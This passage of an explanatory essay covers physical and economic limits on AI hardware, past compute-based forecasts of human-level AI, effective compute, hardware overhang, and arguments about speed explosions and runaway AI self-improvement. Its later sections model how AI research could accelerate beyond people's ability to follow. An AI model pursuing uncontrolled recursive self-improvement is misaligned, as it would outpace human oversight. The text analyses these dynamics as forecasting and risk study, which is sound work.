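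Heat constrains chips well before they reach these limits. The B300 gives off its 1,100 watts from about 16 square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much per unit of area as a kitchen hotplate. Stacking chips would shorten the wires and speed up communication, but a cube of chips ten times as wide would produce a thousand times as much heat and have only a hundred times the surface to release it. If engineers could thin B300 chips to a tenth of a millimetre, about 7,500 would fit in the volume of a brain, and together they would give off more than 8 megawatts.

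### The ultimate limits

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how much a computer could do if only the basic laws of physics limited it. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with energy *E* can change from one distinct state to another, so it can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely to energy would yield 9 × 10^16 joules (*E* = *mc*²), enough for 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could store about 10^31 bits.

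Nobody knows how to build such a machine, which would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd's calculation shows only that the brain and today's chips are far below the limits set by fundamental physics. Even this computer would be highly parallel. Each of its bits could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the litre, so distant parts would have to work mostly on their own.

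### Which limit comes first

Memory bandwidth and the delay of exchanges between chips currently limit the speed of a single mind. Designers can ease both limits by packing memory and arithmetic closer together, until heat prevents further gains, as it already has for clock rates.

Long-distance communication delays have the least room to improve. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so even a straight path through a vacuum would cut the travel time by only a third. Inside a building, engineers can still reduce the delays from switches and software. Bandwidth can grow much further, though each extra link uses power and takes up space at the edge of a chip.

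Physics allows much larger machines than today's, so the number of elements depends first on money, electricity and the supply of memory chips. The largest AI data centres now use almost a gigawatt, about as much as 50 million human brains, and Epoch AI estimates that companies can build one that size in about two years. It expects Meta's Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times as much as the largest known site has now.

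The first limit on storage is how much fast memory manufacturers can make. New factories can ease the shortage, but capacitors will still be hard to shrink, and taller stacks of memory are harder to cool. Slow storage has no comparable limit in the foreseeable future.

Reliability will probably reach a practical limit before a physical one. Once a cluster is large enough, adding another thousand chips would cause interruptions that lose more useful work than the new chips contribute. Thermal noise becomes a serious problem only when chips use far less energy per bit than they do now, and designers could then either use more energy per bit or correct more errors.

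## Forecasts built on hardware trends

Many people have used the steady growth of computing power to predict when machines will match the human mind. They usually estimate how many operations per second a human-level mind needs, then extend the trend in computing power to find the year it reaches that number.

### Four forecasts and their record

Bostrom's 1997 paper estimated when supercomputers would match the brain's processing power. His low estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations a second, came from Moravec, and his high one, 10^17, from his own count of signals. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, about six doublings short of the low estimate and sixteen short of the high one. Assuming a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024.

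Both hardware forecasts came true, but human-level AI did not arrive when they did. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018.

Bostrom knew that software was a separate problem, but his claims about it have proved less accurate. He guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them by about 2012. He also thought that backpropagation, the usual way of computing a network's gradients, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train models with trillions of parameters. He set memory aside because computers had always had about one byte of it for each operation per second. A Blackwell accelerator has about one byte for every 12,000 operations per second. In 2008 he added that he had only meant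 to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, which he thought was less than 50% likely.

Three other well-known forecasts are based on the same idea. Moravec published one in 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published another in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and Ajeya Cotra wrote the third for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra's forecast is about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

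| Forecast | Assumption | Prediction | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1997 | A mind needs 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second | Supercomputers get there by 2004–2008 or 2015–2024 | Hardware on time, in 2005 and 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions a second | Cheap computers fit for humanlike robots in the 2020s | Hardware on time; no robot has a person's general abilities |
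| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 operations a second | $1,000 buys this by about 2020; human-level AI by about 2030 | Hardware late; second date still open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training takes 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2052 | Still open; in 2022 she moved the date to about 2040 |

Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost $1,600 in 2022, does about 1.6 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. That meets Moravec's target, but at that price $1,000 bought only a hundredth of the speed Kurzweil forecast. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, Kurzweil's $1,000 machine will arrive around 2034.

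The predicted dates for hardware were fairly accurate, but they were little help in predicting when AI would arrive. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concluded that software was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide. He listed earlier forecasts, such as the statistician I. J. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He would himself have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040.

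This may understate the role of hardware. Backpropagation was already well known in the 1980s, but it became impressive only when researchers could train far larger networks. Hardware was necessary for that success, even though nobody could have predicted its date by counting synapses.

### What the method leaves out

A mind takes far more computation to train than to run. Training the example system's model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Blue Gene/L exceeded Moravec's estimate of a brain's operations per second, but it would have needed over 700 years to complete that training run.

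Cotra's report, usually known as "biological anchors", therefore estimates the computation needed for training. Its lowest anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, at 10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. The highest, 10^41 FLOP, is a guess at all the computation nervous systems have done during evolution. Four more anchors lie in between. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and asked when somebody would be able and willing to pay for a training run of that size.

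Google's PaLM passed the lowest anchor in 2022 without coming near human ability, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight. If the computation available for training grows tenfold a year, it will reach the highest anchor 17 years after the lowest. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, the gap is almost a century.

Cotra's growth rates now look too low. She assumed that performance per dollar would double about every two and a half years, and that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Epoch AI's recent figure implies that performance per dollar doubles about every 1.7 years, and most current estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the computation needed halves in less than a year.

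Forecasts based on the price of computing also leave out shrinking budgets, which can cancel the gains from better chips. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec recalls that AI researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Budgets fell about as fast as computers improved, so for decades AI programs ran at around a million instructions a second, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect.

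Genewein and colleagues combine hardware, spending and algorithms into one measure, effective compute. It counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. They estimate that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing every year, that investment grows 2.5-fold, and that algorithms need a third as much computation for the same result:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year because every factor is uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware supplies about a sixth of the growth. Ten years at this rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, while better hardware alone would take 57 years to do the same. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

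The figure for algorithms is the least certain of the three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated threefold for initial training, and in 2026 Ho estimated tenfold for the whole process of making a model. Over a decade, the lowest rate gives a 58-fold gain and the highest a ten-billion-fold gain.

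Part of the trouble is that nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much models have improved and credit algorithms with whatever the growth in training computation doesn't explain. This goes wrong if new algorithms pay off only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model's capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training computation. Better algorithms help only until *A* catches up with *T*. After that, somebody has to buy more hardware before a new idea is any use, and it would be a mistake to multiply the two trends as if they were independent. The real dependence may be weaker. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large models because their companies kept building larger ones, and with a fixed supply of chips they might have looked for others.

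### Hardware overhang

If hardware reached the level a mind needs twenty years before the software did, surplus computing power would build up in the meantime. Writers on AI call this surplus a hardware overhang. The first human-level program could then run at once in millions of copies, or at many times human speed, and the world would have little warning. If the software came early instead, the program would need the largest machines in existence and would spread only as fast as companies could build more of them.

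Something like an overhang existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI designs. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work already happened on computers. According to the essay, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year would give less than 200-fold over the same period.

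But this was mostly a surplus of factories and customers, not of idle AI computers, and demand caught up with it. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had frequent outages. Second Thoughts reports that the company's attempts to free up computing capacity accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times, and one of these faults lasted over a month. Memory makers could not keep up with demand either. A better program released in 2026 would not have had a large stock of unused accelerators to run on.

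A shortage doesn't rule out a sudden spread, though, because owners can reassign chips from other work. Training also creates an overhang, because it takes far more hardware than running a single copy. About 1,000 Blackwell accelerators could train the example model in three months if they reached 35% of their peak 16-bit speed. The same chips could then run about 30,000 conversations at once, each at eight times human reading speed.

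Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for AI researchers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The classic overhang, in which hardware sits idle everywhere, does not describe 2026 well, but a large overhang could still develop inside a single company.

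### The speed explosion

Hardware forecasts normally assume that people design the hardware. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if machines took over the job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the idea briefly in 1996, in a passage that Chalmers quotes: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is a year as the designers experience it. Once the designers are programs, each doubling of speed lets them do the next two years of work in half the time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and so on:

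2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years

If the first doubling of speed took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the tenth would take a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. After four years, speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process first, but thinks machines could still become far faster than humans. He separates this idea from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a cleverer successor, because either could happen without the other. Yudkowsky expected the singularity by 2021 and later marked his article obsolete.

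Chips are getting harder to improve, but that alone wouldn't prevent a speed explosion unless each doubling took at least twice as much work as the one before. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Spread over about twenty doublings, that is roughly 15% more work for each doubling than for the last. At that rate the series still has a finite sum, which rises only from 4 years to about 4.7.

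Manufacturing is a much bigger obstacle. Existing factories can switch to a new design, but an advanced chip takes about three months to make, however fast its designers think. If production takes three months of the initial two-year cycle and design takes the rest, ten doublings take six years. If production and testing take 18 months, ten doublings take 16 years, not much less than the 20 years human designers would need. In both cases the time per doubling levels off near the production time, so the total no longer converges on a four-year limit.

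Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero, no matter how large the improvement on each trip. Many economic models leave out this condition. They assume that capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^*r*, so any *r* above 1 makes *A* infinite by some date. If *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A* instead, it outruns every exponential but stays finite, though it could still grow far too fast for people to follow.

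The argument also depends on serial speed continuing to double. That was a reasonable assumption in 1985, when clock rates were rising about 30% a year. Since 2004 they have risen 2.5% a year. At that rate, a doubling takes 28 years, and the series adds up to 56 years instead of four. Memory bandwidth, which matters more for a language model, doubles in a little over three years. Today's hardware trends mainly make it possible to run more minds, which is usually worth less than running them faster. These trends better fit another of Solomonoff's ideas, a population explosion of artificial researchers.

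### Does scarce hardware limit self-improvement?

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress:

- Software: AI systems find better algorithms and training data, and the improved systems join the research almost at once.
- Chip design: they design better chips, which then have to go through a factory.
- Chip production: they help to build more factories and data centres, which takes years.

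The current dispute is mostly about software, because that is the only loop that could run quickly on the chips that already exist.

Those who think software progress could keep accelerating point to the ratio *r* between the growth of software efficiency and the growth of the research effort behind it. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If they double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With *r* above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the efficiency again, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half.

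The best argument on the other side is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company doubles its researchers on the same chips, each researcher can run half as many experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data to mean that a runaway is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but remains possible if small experiments are informative enough. Greenblatt and his critics disagreed over the same question.

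Training time is also a limit, since a large run can take three months or more. Ord argues that a loop that needs a new training run in each cycle can't keep speeding up forever. Developers might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

Using more hardware to run more copies of an AI may also be a poor substitute for better researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much work it does per unit of computing on those tasks. Models that ignore this difference imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models.

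In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in human staff or computing. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index and assumed that *r* is 1, in which case each extra point must make AI research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when such tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% a point. The feedback is therefore not yet strong enough, since passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

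The margin is thinner than it looks, because if *r* were 1.9, the highest estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the same fourfold gain would be enough. On the other hand, the engineers estimated the gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think their estimate is very likely too high. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. Their result is reasonable evidence that a runaway had not begun by 2026, but it gives little reason to rule one out in the next few years.

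The two hardware loops are slower but could relieve the shortage. Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which allow larger training runs and more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already visible in the growth of AI companies. It depends on things that software can't easily speed up, including power, capital and public consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.
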